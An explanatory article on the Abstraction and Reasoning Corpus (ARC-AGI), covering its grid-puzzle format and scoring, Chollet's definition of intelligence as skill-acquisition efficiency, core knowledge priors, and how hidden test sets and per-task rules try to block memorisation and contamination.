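# The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus as a test of fluid intelligence, and what solving it shows about abstraction in language models

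## What an ARC puzzle is and how it is scored

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a series of visual puzzles that test how well a person or machine handles unfamiliar problems. The solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, works out the rule behind the change, and applies it to a new grid. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in November 2019 with the paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Psychologists call the ability to solve unfamiliar problems fluid intelligence, as distinct from the knowledge and skills a person already has. The puzzles resemble Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test format from the 1930s.

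Chollet and Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the series under the name ARC-AGI (for "artificial general intelligence"). Of its three versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of static grid puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games. Solvers now score close to the maximum on the first two, and GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, has solved the third under one of two test setups, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

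### The format of a task

An ARC puzzle is called a task. It has several demonstration pairs, each with an input grid and its correct output, followed by a test input whose output the solver must produce. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a minimum of two demonstration pairs and a median of three. Most tasks have two to five, though EvalScope, a third-party toolkit for testing models, lists up to ten for ARC-AGI-2. Tasks usually have one test input, and occasionally two or three.

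A grid is a rectangle of cells, anywhere from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30, and each cell holds one of ten colours. In the 2019 collection, the median grid height was nine cells and the median width was ten. The output grid can differ in size from the input, so the solver chooses its height and width and then fills in every cell.

No two tasks share a rule, so practice on one gives little direct help with the next. In one of Chollet's examples, a red object slides towards a blue one until they touch. In another, a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle, and in a third, the solver must count the objects and pick the one that appears most often. The tasks use no words and no pictures of real things, but they assume what Chollet calls core knowledge priors, which are basic notions, such as objects, number and simple geometry, that people are thought to have from birth or early childhood.

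An answer is correct only if it has the right dimensions and every cell matches. If a task has more than one test input, Chollet's original rule requires a correct grid for each. A solver's score is the percentage of tasks it gets completely right, with no partial credit for answers that come close. Official scores come from tasks that the organisers do not publish.

In 2019, Chollet allowed three attempts per test input, because a task might be slightly ambiguous or a solver might make a mistake entering the grid. After each attempt, the solver was told only whether the answer was right. Chollet and colleagues give the current limit as two, although *ARC AGI 2*, the public code repository for the second version, still lists three.

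### A worked example

Here is a small invented task with three demonstration pairs. Each digit stands for a colour: 0 is black, 2 red, 3 green, 4 yellow and 5 grey.

```
Demonstration 1
input             output
0 0 0 0 0 4 4     0 0 0 0 0 0 0
2 2 0 0 0 0 0     2 2 0 0 0 0 0
2 2 0 0 0 0 0     2 2 0 0 0 0 0
2 0 0 3 0 0 0     2 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 3 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0 0 0

Demonstration 2
input             output
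0 0 0 0 0 2 0     0 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 2 0     0 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 3 3 3 0 2 0     0 3 3 3 0 0 0
0 3 3 3 0 0 0     0 3 3 3 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0 4     0 0 0 0 0 0 0

Demonstration 3
input             output
5 0 0 0 0 0 0     5 0 0 0 0 0 0
5 0 0 0 3 3 0     5 0 0 0 0 0 0
5 0 0 0 3 3 0     5 0 0 0 0 0 0
5 0 0 0 0 0 0     5 0 0 0 0 0 0
5 0 0 0 0 2 2     5 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

The intended rule is "keep the largest shape and erase the rest". To follow it, a solver has to treat black as background, group touching cells of one colour into shapes, count the cells in each shape, and copy only the largest to the output. Nothing in the task explains these steps, but Chollet's list of assumed notions covers them all, and he gives finding the largest object as an example of what a task may require.

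The demonstrations rule out several other guesses. Colour cannot determine which shape survives, because the red shape survives in Demonstration 1 and disappears in Demonstration 2. "Keep the highest shape" fails on Demonstration 1, where the yellow pair is at the top. "Keep the tallest" fails on Demonstration 2, where the red line is taller than the green block that survives. But in all three inputs the largest shape is also the leftmost, so "keep the leftmost shape" fits just as well as "keep the largest".

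On some test inputs the difference does not matter:

```
test input        largest kept      leftmost kept
0 0 0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0 0 0
4 4 4 0 0 0 0     4 4 4 0 0 0 0     4 4 4 0 0 0 0
4 0 4 0 0 2 0     4 0 4 0 0 0 0     4 0 4 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 2 0     0 0 0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 3 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

The yellow shape is both largest and leftmost, so the two rules give the same grid, and a solver using either one gets full marks. On the next test input they come apart:

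```
test input        largest kept      leftmost kept
3 0 0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0 0 0     3 0 0 0 0 0 0
3 0 0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0 0 0     3 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 2 2 2     0 0 0 0 2 2 2     0 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 2 2 2     0 0 0 0 2 2 2     0 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 4 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

Here the leftmost rule produces a wrong answer, even though 27 of its 35 cells match the correct grid. An all-black grid would match 29. This is a good argument for exact marking, because partial credit could give a solver that understood nothing a higher score than one that found a plausible rule. Blind guessing is hopeless under exact marking, because even if the solver knows the size of the output, there are 10^35 ways to fill 35 cells with ten colours.

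"Keep the leftmost" is a shortcut, an unintended rule that fits the examples without capturing the intended concept. The score depends only on the finished grid, so a shortcut that happens to give the right output earns the same point as the intended rule. The second attempt makes the score even harder to interpret, because a solver that has noticed both rules can submit one grid for each and pass without deciding between them. A designer could rule out this shortcut by adding a fourth demonstration in which the largest shape is on the right. Being sure that no other shortcut remains is much harder, because any handful of examples fits many rules and the designer has to think of each shortcut in order to block it.

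### How a grid reaches a language model

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word, part of a word or a single character. It answers a question by producing one token at a time, each based on all the text before it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses the label "base LLM" for a model that answers this way without extended reasoning.

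A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The length of this chain varies greatly. Chollet and colleagues report that on one ARC-AGI-1 task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons at greater length, used 138,000.

Both kinds of model usually receive the puzzle as text. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, a task is natively a set of lists of integers, and the coloured picture is one way of displaying them. The prompt gives each grid row by row, like the grids above but with commas and brackets. EvalScope's prompts for ARC-AGI-2 average about 8,000 characters, and the longest has more than 25,000. The model must reply with a grid in the same notation. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, ARC Prize's own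 prompt does not mention the benchmark or which colour each digit stands for.

Writing a grid out as text, row by row, separates cells that touch vertically. In the last test input above, the two green cells touch, and a person sees a single upright bar. In the text, they become a 3, six zeros and another 3. The red rectangle becomes three 2s, four zeros and three more 2s. In a grid 30 cells wide, 29 other numbers separate a cell from the one directly below it. The model therefore has to work out which cells are neighbours from their positions in the sequence, while a person can see this at a glance.

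A model that accepts images can instead receive the grid as a picture of coloured squares, as people see it. Cells that touch in the puzzle then also touch in the input. But the model has to judge exactly where each cell begins and ends, and one miscounted row makes the answer wrong, because every cell must match. A wrong answer can therefore come from misreading the grid as well as from missing the rule, and the score is the same in both cases.

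A harness is the software that runs a model in a test. It controls what information the model receives, what it keeps from earlier steps and which tools it can use. For a static puzzle, a harness may do little more than send the prompt and compare the reply with the correct grid. Some harnesses also check a proposed rule against the demonstration pairs and prompt the model to revise it if the rule fails.

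Designing a harness involves many more choices for the games of ARC-AGI-3, because a game can run to hundreds of moves and each move brings a new screen of 64 by 64 cells. Each screen has 4,096 cells, and OpenAI's models need about one token for each character of grid text. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. That limit leaves room for at most 42 screens.

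ARC Prize now reports results under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense the conversation when it grows long.

### The three versions

ARC-AGI-1 remained hard for machines for about five years. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches, attributes its eventual weakness to the tasks themselves. Most needed only one or two steps of reasoning, and a program with enough computing power could find many of the answers by trying huge numbers of candidate rules. ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but used more complex rules. ARC-AGI-3 dropped the demonstration pairs. A preview with six games appeared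 in July 2025, and the full version followed on 25 March 2026.

| Version | Year | Format | What the makers added, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Static puzzles; grids up to 30 by 30, ten colours | A new rule for every task and only a few examples of it, so that memorised answers and large amounts of training data would not help |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Same as ARC-AGI-1 | Rules with several dependent steps, rules that change with context, and shapes that act as symbols, to test deeper reasoning and defeat trial-and-error search |
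| ARC-AGI-3 | 2026 | Turn-based games; 64 by 64 grid, 16 colours, no instructions | Exploring, finding out the goal and planning, to test whether a system can learn by acting when nobody supplies examples |

The makers' stated aim is to measure the gap that remains between machines and people, and they accept that this gap moves as models improve. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* gives the design principle as "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI." Because the designers look for tasks that people do easily and current models do badly, a low score at launch is partly a result of that selection and is weak evidence about how long the tasks will stay difficult. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ARC Prize is already working on a fourth version, due in early 2027, with tasks that call for new ideas.

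## Fluid intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

In 1943, the psychologist Raymond Cattell divided general intelligence into fluid intelligence and crystallised intelligence, which is the knowledge and skill a person gains through schooling and experience. He later developed the theory with his former student John Horn. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) give the example of an adolescent who has about as much fluid intelligence as an adult but less crystallised intelligence, having had less time to learn.

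Raven's Progressive Matrices are designed to measure fluid intelligence. The person sees a short sequence of simple shapes and picks from a list the shape that best continues it. This takes no vocabulary or general knowledge, so psychologists often use the test when they are worried about language or cultural bias. But Legg and Hutter point out that most IQ tests, including Raven's, measure learning only indirectly. These tests record which problems a person can solve when tested, while a "dynamic" test would give feedback after each problem and measure how quickly the person adapts. ARC is a little like a dynamic test, because the solver can learn from the demonstration pairs.

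IQ tests also depend on the assumption that the test-taker was not built to answer IQ questions. This is a safe assumption for people, but a computer could be built for that purpose. Legg and Hutter describe a machine with separate algorithms for shape patterns, number sequences and verbal analogies, which might get a respectable IQ score and be almost useless at anything else. In the 1960s, T. G. Evans had already written a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests.

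### How developers can buy skill

Chollet starts from the problem that skill at a task is evidence of general learning ability in people but not in machines. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could not play another game, or even cope with a change to the rules of chess, unless its engineers rewrote it. In Chollet's view, the intelligence in such a case lies in the engineers' work that produced the program.

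A developer can raise a system's skill at a task without making it any better at learning, either by building in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by adding training data. Chollet illustrates the second method with a program that uses a lookup table of situations and the right response to each. Given a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and gives the same response. With enough entries, it could master any video game for which the developer can generate unlimited examples. Adding entries makes the program more skilful, but no better at handling a situation unlike any in the table.

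His practical example is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players in a version of the game restricted to 16 of its more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

By this argument, high skill is not enough to establish intelligence, though a system trained on a lot of data could still be good at learning. Chollet judged in 2019 that the deep learning models of the time were much like the lookup table, but he accepted that later ones might generalise better. He argued that to find out, researchers would have to measure how much knowledge and data a system needs to reach a given level of skill, and how far the task differs from what the system has encountered before.

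### Degrees of generalisation

Generalisation is the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. Chollet distinguishes several degrees of it:

- **None.** A program plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible position, so nothing unexpected can happen.
- **Local.** A system handles new cases of a familiar kind after seeing many examples. An image classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs can sort new photographs of cats and dogs.
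- **Broad.** A system handles a whole category of tasks, including situations that its makers could not have foreseen. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make a cup of coffee would qualify.
- **Extreme.** A system handles entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with anything it has met. In 2019, Chollet's only examples were humans and possibly other intelligent species.

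Chollet designed ARC to measure broad generalisation, so even if the test works as he intended, a high score is not evidence of extreme generalisation.

Chollet also distinguishes between situations that are new only to a system and those that are new to its developers too. Machine learning researchers usually test a system on examples kept out of its training data. These are new to the system, but the developers may know what kind to expect. Suppose an engineer studies a hundred puzzles, notices that they come in ten types, and writes a program with a solution for each type. The program can then solve puzzles it has never processed, but only because the engineer worked out how to solve each type in advance. Chollet uses the term "developer-aware generalisation" for success in situations that are new to both the system and its developers. This definition in effect treats the developers as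 part of the system.

People also generalise in this sense, if we treat evolution as the developer. They learn to play the piano and do linear algebra, which their ancestors never encountered while the human brain was evolving.

### The formula

Chollet's formula measures how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, relative to its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

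```
Intelligence = average over tasks T of
               [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]
```

θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the task's value, meaning how much the evaluator cares about it. C is a curriculum, the sequence of situations and feedback that the system receives during training, and p(C) is the probability of that curriculum. The sum (Σ) includes only the curricula that bring the system up to the required skill, so a system that learns the task only some of the time gets a lower result. The average runs over all the tasks in a chosen range, which Chollet calls the scope.

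The remaining terms are generalisation difficulty (GD), priors (P) and experience (E). Chollet defines them with algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. A string of a trillion zeros contains little information because a short program can print it. A long string of random digits contains a lot because the shortest way to produce it is usually to write it out.

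Let S be the shortest program that solves the task to the required level, and H(S) its length. H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when X is available for free. The three terms are then:

```
P  = [ H(S) − H(S | initial system) ] / H(S)

E  = Σ over training steps of
     [ H(S | system) − H(S | system, new data) ] / H(S)

GD = H(S | initial system, shortest training solution) / H(S)
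```

Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains before training. If S is 1,000 bits long, and a 900-bit program with access to the initial system could produce it, the priors are 0.1. Knowledge irrelevant to the task adds almost nothing to this share.

Experience is the relevant information in the training data that is new to the system. Repeating an example adds no experience once the system has absorbed it. If a slow learner needs to see the same example ten times, each repetition counts as experience because it still contains information the learner has not taken in.

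Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is missing from the initial system and the shortest program that handles all the training examples perfectly. Chollet gives an example with points on a line, where the training data labels −0.75 "false" and 0.15 "true". The short rule "true if greater than zero" fits both points but mislabels the test point, −0.1, which should be "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

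The invented ARC task with the largest and leftmost shapes has the same structure, if "keep the leftmost" is the shorter program. But if the shortest rule that fits the demonstrations also solves the test input, the generalisation difficulty is zero, and the task adds nothing to the system's intelligence. This is odd for a puzzle test, because a short rule can be very hard to find, and the formula counts only the information in the rule, not the work of finding it. Chollet admits that the definition may seem counter-intuitive, but argues that preparing for an uncertain future takes more information than summarising the past. He does not expect the simplest rule that fits an ARC task's demonstrations to work well on its test input.

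If systems A and B learn the same task and always succeed, and ω × θ equals 1, the formula reduces to GD / (P + E).

| | Priors | Experience | Difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 = 2.0 |
| System B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 / 1.0 = 0.8 |

The systems are equally skilled, but A counts as two and a half times as intelligent because it needed less information to reach that level of skill.

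This calculation gives both systems a difficulty of 0.8. In the full formula, however, difficulty depends on what the system already contains as well as on the task and the training data. B starts with 0.6 of the solution, so at most 0.4 can be missing. Its difficulty is therefore at most 0.4, not 0.8, and its result is at most 0.4 / 1.0 = 0.4. A starts with only 0.1 of the solution, so its difficulty can still be 0.8, and its result stays at 2.0. Built-in knowledge thus lowers the result by both increasing the denominator and limiting the numerator. A system that contains the whole solution from the start gets zero, however well it performs.

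### Core knowledge priors

Nobody can measure a system's priors exactly, so Chollet tries to hold them constant. ARC tasks are supposed to require only the core knowledge priors, which he takes from the work of the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. Developers are free to build the same knowledge into their machines.

Spelke and Kinzler (2007), in *Core knowledge*, argue that the human mind has a small number of core systems, on which people build everything they learn later. They reject the views that the mind is a blank slate or a collection of hundreds of specialised devices. The evidence comes from infants, from monkeys and other animals, and from adults in very different cultures, including Amazonian groups with little or no schooling. The paper describes four systems, and ARC draws on all of them.

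| Core system | What it covers | What ARC tasks ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things hold together, move along continuous paths, and affect each other only by contact | Grouping cells into shapes, seeing a shape despite noise or an obstruction, moving a shape until it touches another |
| Agents | Agents act towards goals, by efficient means | Seeing the change from input to output as purposeful, such as a line that turns at obstacles to reach a target |
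| Number | Approximate quantities, which can be compared, added and subtracted | Counting and sorting, with quantities below about ten |
| Geometry | Distances, angles and directions in the surroundings | Symmetry, rotation, scaling, inside and outside, connecting points |

The restriction is meant to make comparisons fair. If a task used words, arrows or pictures of cats, part of the score would reflect what the solver had learned about language and culture. But a machine with no notion of an object would be at a serious disadvantage in a test full of objects. Chollet complains that IQ tests also rely on background knowledge that their designers never list. Cattell tried to remove the influence of culture from intelligence testing with his Culture Fair test of 1949, but later scholars concluded that this is hard to do.

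ARC's list fits the psychological evidence only loosely. The core number system is imprecise. According to Spelke and Kinzler, six-month-old infants can tell two quantities apart if one is twice the other, and adults using this system need a ratio of 1.15 to 1.3, depending on the task. The ratio of nine objects to eight is only 1.125, so an ARC task that depends on the difference requires exact counting, which people have to learn. The Munduruku, an Amazonian group, compare large quantities as accurately as educated French adults do, but they have no words for exact numbers beyond three and would presumably find such a task difficult.

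The object system is also a poor match for still pictures. Spelke's (2024) *Précis of What Babies Know* describes experiments in which four-month-old infants saw a rod with its middle hidden behind a block. They perceived the rod as a single object only when it moved. ARC grids never move, yet solvers often have to recognise partly hidden shapes in them. The core geometry system mainly represents the layout of a person's surroundings and sometimes fails with movable objects, but studies of the Munduruku suggest that people with little schooling can use geometric information in pictures.

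The list has also changed. Spelke now counts at least six core systems, including one for places, separate from geometry, and one for social beings. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that the exact content of innate knowledge was an open question and that ARC might not capture it well. ARC's assumptions seem closer to what most people learn early than to what everyone is born with. People therefore bring some learned knowledge to the test, although far less than a language model does.

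### Objections to the definition

No program can calculate algorithmic complexity in general, so nobody can work out P, E or GD exactly for a real system. Legg and Hutter's definition has the same problem, which they compare to defining randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, and no finite set of tests can establish that. But if they defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passes them all. On this view, a definition should describe the concept as well as possible, and practical tests can only approximate it. Chollet advises comparing systems with similar priors by fixing a level of skill and seeing which system reaches it with the least experience.

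This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it does not supply the missing numbers. Even approximate values would depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Changing the language changes every length by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for very long programs but can matter for rules as short as those of ARC tasks. "Keep the largest shape" might take one line in a language with a built-in command for finding shapes and dozens of lines in a language without one. The shares assigned to priors and difficulty could then differ greatly between the two languages.

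A second objection is that the definition puts humans at the centre. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply equally to people, animals and machines of any design. They collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts and receives information in return, and an environment can be a game, a puzzle or any other situation that a computer could simulate. Their formula is:

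```
Υ(agent) = Σ over environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(agent, μ)
```

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the environment's shortest description. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Deep Blue would score very low, because it does well at chess but fails in a huge number of simpler environments.

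Chollet replies that no single scale of this kind makes sense. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which all problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Any method that beats chance on some problems does so because it suits them, and this applies to human intelligence too. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but they are bad at finding the longest one, and they can hardly handle shapes in four dimensions. He concludes that researchers have to choose a range of tasks, and that human tasks are the only range they can currently assess meaningfully.

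The theorem does not refute Legg and Hutter, because it assumes that every problem has equal weight, whereas they give simple environments more. But their weighting depends on the choice of a reference computer, and they concede that a different choice can change which of two agents ranks higher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects their use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, to justify the weighting. Chollet's practical point therefore stands, but it supports a narrower claim. A system that does well by his measure is general across the tasks that people care about, but may not be general across others.

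The two definitions differ most sharply over knowledge that a system has from the start. Legg and Hutter measure an agent's results, regardless of how it achieves them. If an impossibly large table of precomputed answers let a machine succeed in a vast range of environments, they would call it highly intelligent. By Chollet's formula, the machine would score close to zero because it had the answers before it learned anything. Fast learning raises a system's score under both definitions. An agent that learns slowly earns less reward while it learns, so it also scores lower on Legg and Hutter's measure.

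*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) separates intelligence from learning altogether and treats learning efficiency as another dimension. Its example is a language model whose parameters can no longer change. The model cannot learn, but the paper counts it as intelligent in any domain where it reliably gives correct answers. Chollet would call such a model a "skill program", the product of an intelligent process. Neither description quite fits a language model that is solving an ARC task. Its parameters usually stay fixed, but it has to work out a new rule from the demonstration pairs in its prompt, which is the kind of adaptation Chollet wants to measure.

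Some of this disagreement is about definitions. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applied several definitions of artificial general intelligence to the claim that current systems already qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under a definition based on performance but failed under one based on acquiring skills. Chollet offers his definition as a useful target for research, not as the only correct one. It can serve that purpose even if there is more to intelligence than efficient learning, as one speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) suspects.

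### From the formula to a percentage

In the formula's terms, an ARC score measures skill, with every task given the same value. Systems A and B would get the same score, although A's rating under the formula is at least five times B's.

ARC is designed to control the other terms. Each task comes with only a few demonstration pairs, which limits experience. The tasks draw on a short list of priors, and the official tasks are new to developers, which is meant to keep generalisation difficulty high. If this works, a solver can score highly only by learning efficiently, and its score is a fair indication of intelligence in Chollet's sense.

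The assumption about priors is the hardest to maintain for language models. In Chollet's framework, everything a system learned before it saw a task counts as a prior, so a model's priors include whatever it learned from its training text. This does not automatically give the model a low rating, because only priors that shorten the solution to the task affect the rating. Training on millions of pages of history does not help a model solve a grid puzzle, but training on thousands of similar puzzles may give it most of the solution in advance. A correct answer earns the same score in either case. In 2019, Chollet recommended against using such a test on systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. Language models have learned a great deal about mathematics and programming, so a strict reading of this recommendation would exclude them from comparison with people.

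Chollet listed other gaps when he published the test. He had no measure of how much generalisation each task required, and suggested estimating it from how well people did on the task. No one had shown that ARC scores predict performance on anything else. He also thought that marking each task right or wrong gave too little detail, and proposed an interactive format in which the solver could keep asking for new examples until it answered reliably. The score would be the amount of feedback it needed, which is much closer to the formula. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to this by measuring action efficiency, or how few moves a player needs compared with people.

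For the static puzzles, ARC Prize publishes the cost per task alongside the score. Cost is only a rough substitute for efficiency in Chollet's sense, because his formula leaves out computing power, though he mentions computation, time and energy as other kinds of efficiency that researchers could add. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote more than 1,400 times as much reasoning as Gemini 3 Pro, although both received the same demonstration pairs. Cost also falls when a company cuts its prices for the same model, and it does not include the data and computing power used in training. A low cost makes it unlikely that a solver tried millions of candidate rules, but a model can also be cheap to run because it learned most of what it needed beforehand.

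## How novelty and secrecy are meant to block memorisation

ARC has two defences against developers who prepare a system for the test with built-in knowledge or extra training data. Each task has its own handmade rule, and the tasks used for official scores are hidden. Both defences are meant to prevent contamination, which occurs when training data contains test items, or material so similar that the test no longer measures learning something new.

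### One rule per task

Chollet made most ARC tasks by hand instead of generating them with a program. If a single program had produced them all, a developer could have worked out how it operated and built a system that solved the whole test without any general ability. He also wanted tasks that nobody could produce in bulk, so that developers could not reach a high score by training on unlimited practice material. This second aim depended on good ARC tasks remaining laborious to invent.

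Tasks with different rules can still share concepts. One might ask for the largest shape and another for the smallest, and whether these are two rules or one is a matter of judgement. For ARC-AGI-2, reviewers compared candidate tasks side by side and treated two as redundant if they thought one program would probably solve both. For ARC-AGI-3, two games count as too similar if a single program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. For example, if the separate solutions have 600 and 400 lines, the games are too similar if a program of 500 lines or fewer can solve both.

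These checks compare ARC tasks only with each other, and nobody can compare them with everything a model might have seen. *ARC AGI 2* concedes that some ARC-AGI-1 tasks were simple enough to overlap with patterns found elsewhere, and describes the newer tasks as entirely novel only "to the best of our knowledge".

### The public, semi-private and private sets

Anyone can download the public tasks and their answers. The semi-private tasks are for testing commercial models, which run on their makers' computers. The private tasks are for competitions, and only a few trusted parties have access to them. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives the sizes below for the first version, *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on an ARC solver, gives those for the second, and *ARC-AGI-3* gives those for the third.

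| Version | Public | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 training tasks, 400 evaluation tasks | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 training tasks, 120 evaluation tasks | 120 | 120 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 demonstration games | 55 | 55 |

The public training tasks introduce the format and concepts that the test requires. The public evaluation tasks let researchers check their systems before an official test. Developers may train on all of them, and OpenAI's o3 had public ARC tasks in its training data.

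The semi-private set dates from mid-2024. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not hand over their best models for testing, so the tester has to send each task to the company's computers through an application programming interface (API). The request contains the demonstration pairs and the test input. The tester keeps the correct output, but if the company stored the request, its staff could solve the puzzle themselves, and the model's own reply may already be correct. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), that Anthropic model solved 97.5% of the semi-private tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% of those in ARC-AGI-2, so a log of its replies would contain nearly all the correct answers.

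ARC Prize therefore requires companies to agree not to retain any test data. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its official tests on Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic's terms for the model required the company to retain data. When companies do agree, ARC Prize has to trust them to delete the data. It also keeps web search switched off, because a model's search queries could put hidden tasks on the web. It still expects that some tasks may leak over time, and it relies on releasing a new version of the test roughly every year.

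The foundation also compares each system's scores on public and semi-private tasks. A large gap suggests overfitting, meaning the system has adapted to the particular examples it trained on and does worse on new ones. In the 2024 results, Ryan Greenblatt's system scored 42% on the public evaluation tasks and 43% on the semi-private ones, while a system by Ekin Akyürek and colleagues scored 62.8% and 47.5%. If the semi-private tasks were harder, both systems should have done worse on them, so difficulty alone is a poor explanation for the second gap.

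If the gap between public and hidden scores shrinks over time, the hidden tasks may have leaked. But the gap also shrinks when models improve generally. Once a model solves 97% of the hidden tasks, its public score can be at most three percentage points higher, whether or not any tasks have leaked.

The private set avoids this exposure because competitors submit their software and the organisers run it on machines with no internet connection. For ARC-AGI-2, *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* gives the limits as 12 hours on ordinary processors or on four L4 graphics chips, with 1 GB of disk space. The largest commercial models cannot take part, so all their official scores come from the semi-private sets.

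### Four things called memorisation

People who say a model has "memorised" ARC can mean several things, and novelty and secrecy do not work equally well against them.

The simplest form of memorisation is **item recall**, in which the model reproduces an answer after seeing the exact task and its answer during training. Hiding the tasks prevents this unless they leak. Giving every task its own rule makes answers recalled from public tasks useless on hidden ones, but does not protect a hidden task that has leaked.

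**Format recognition** is much weaker. A model that recognises an ARC puzzle can use what it has learned about the format, such as that digits stand for colours and that rules often involve moving, counting or reflecting shapes. Neither novelty nor secrecy prevents this, and the public training tasks exist partly to teach it. It is not much of a problem in itself, since people who take the test also get an introduction to the format, but it does help the model choose which rules to try first.

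In **dense practice**, the model has trained on so many similar tasks that a hidden task contains little that is new to it, even if it has never seen that task or its answer. Keeping the tasks secret does not prevent this, and giving each task a unique rule helps only if the hidden rules differ enough from the practised ones.

In **test-specific engineering**, people build their own understanding of the test into the harness, much as Chollet's engineer wrote a program for each type of puzzle. Secrecy stops them only from writing a solution to a particular hidden task. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the extreme example of a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves, but would be useless on any other game.

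| | Does hiding the tasks stop it? | Does a new rule for each task stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Item recall | Yes, unless they leak | Only for answers to other tasks |
| Format recognition | No | No |
| Dense practice | No | Only if the new rules are unlike the practised ones |
| Test-specific engineering | Partly | Partly |

The foundation hired researchers to find out how far engineering could go. They built harnesses around three public ARC-AGI-3 games, and the foundation then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not been able to use. A harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another. The paper concludes that such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. But neither game was among the three the researchers worked with, so the example supports a weaker conclusion, since the harness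 evidently carried over to one unfamiliar game and not the other.

For official scores of commercial models, Chollet rules out any harness made for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but he allows general settings available to every customer, according to the news site The Decoder. The competitions are different because their entrants set out to build systems for ARC.

### How to beat a secret set without a leak

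A developer can use a language model to produce its own practice material:

1. The model studies the public tasks and invents new ones in the same style.
2. It tries to solve them, writing out its reasoning.
3. A program checks the answers.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
5. The improved model goes back to the first step.

The third step is possible because ARC rules are exact. A short program for "keep the largest shape" can produce the correct output for any number of random grids. Once the model has written such a program, checking an answer takes a fraction of a second and no human effort. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the loop can cover millions of tasks, enough to reduce or even remove the model's need to work out anything new during the test.

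Suppose a hidden task is to keep the largest shape and then flip it upside down. A model that has practised thousands of tasks about size, thousands about reflection and many that combine the two has little left to discover. As with Chollet's lookup table, the model gets full marks through practice rather than by working out the rule.

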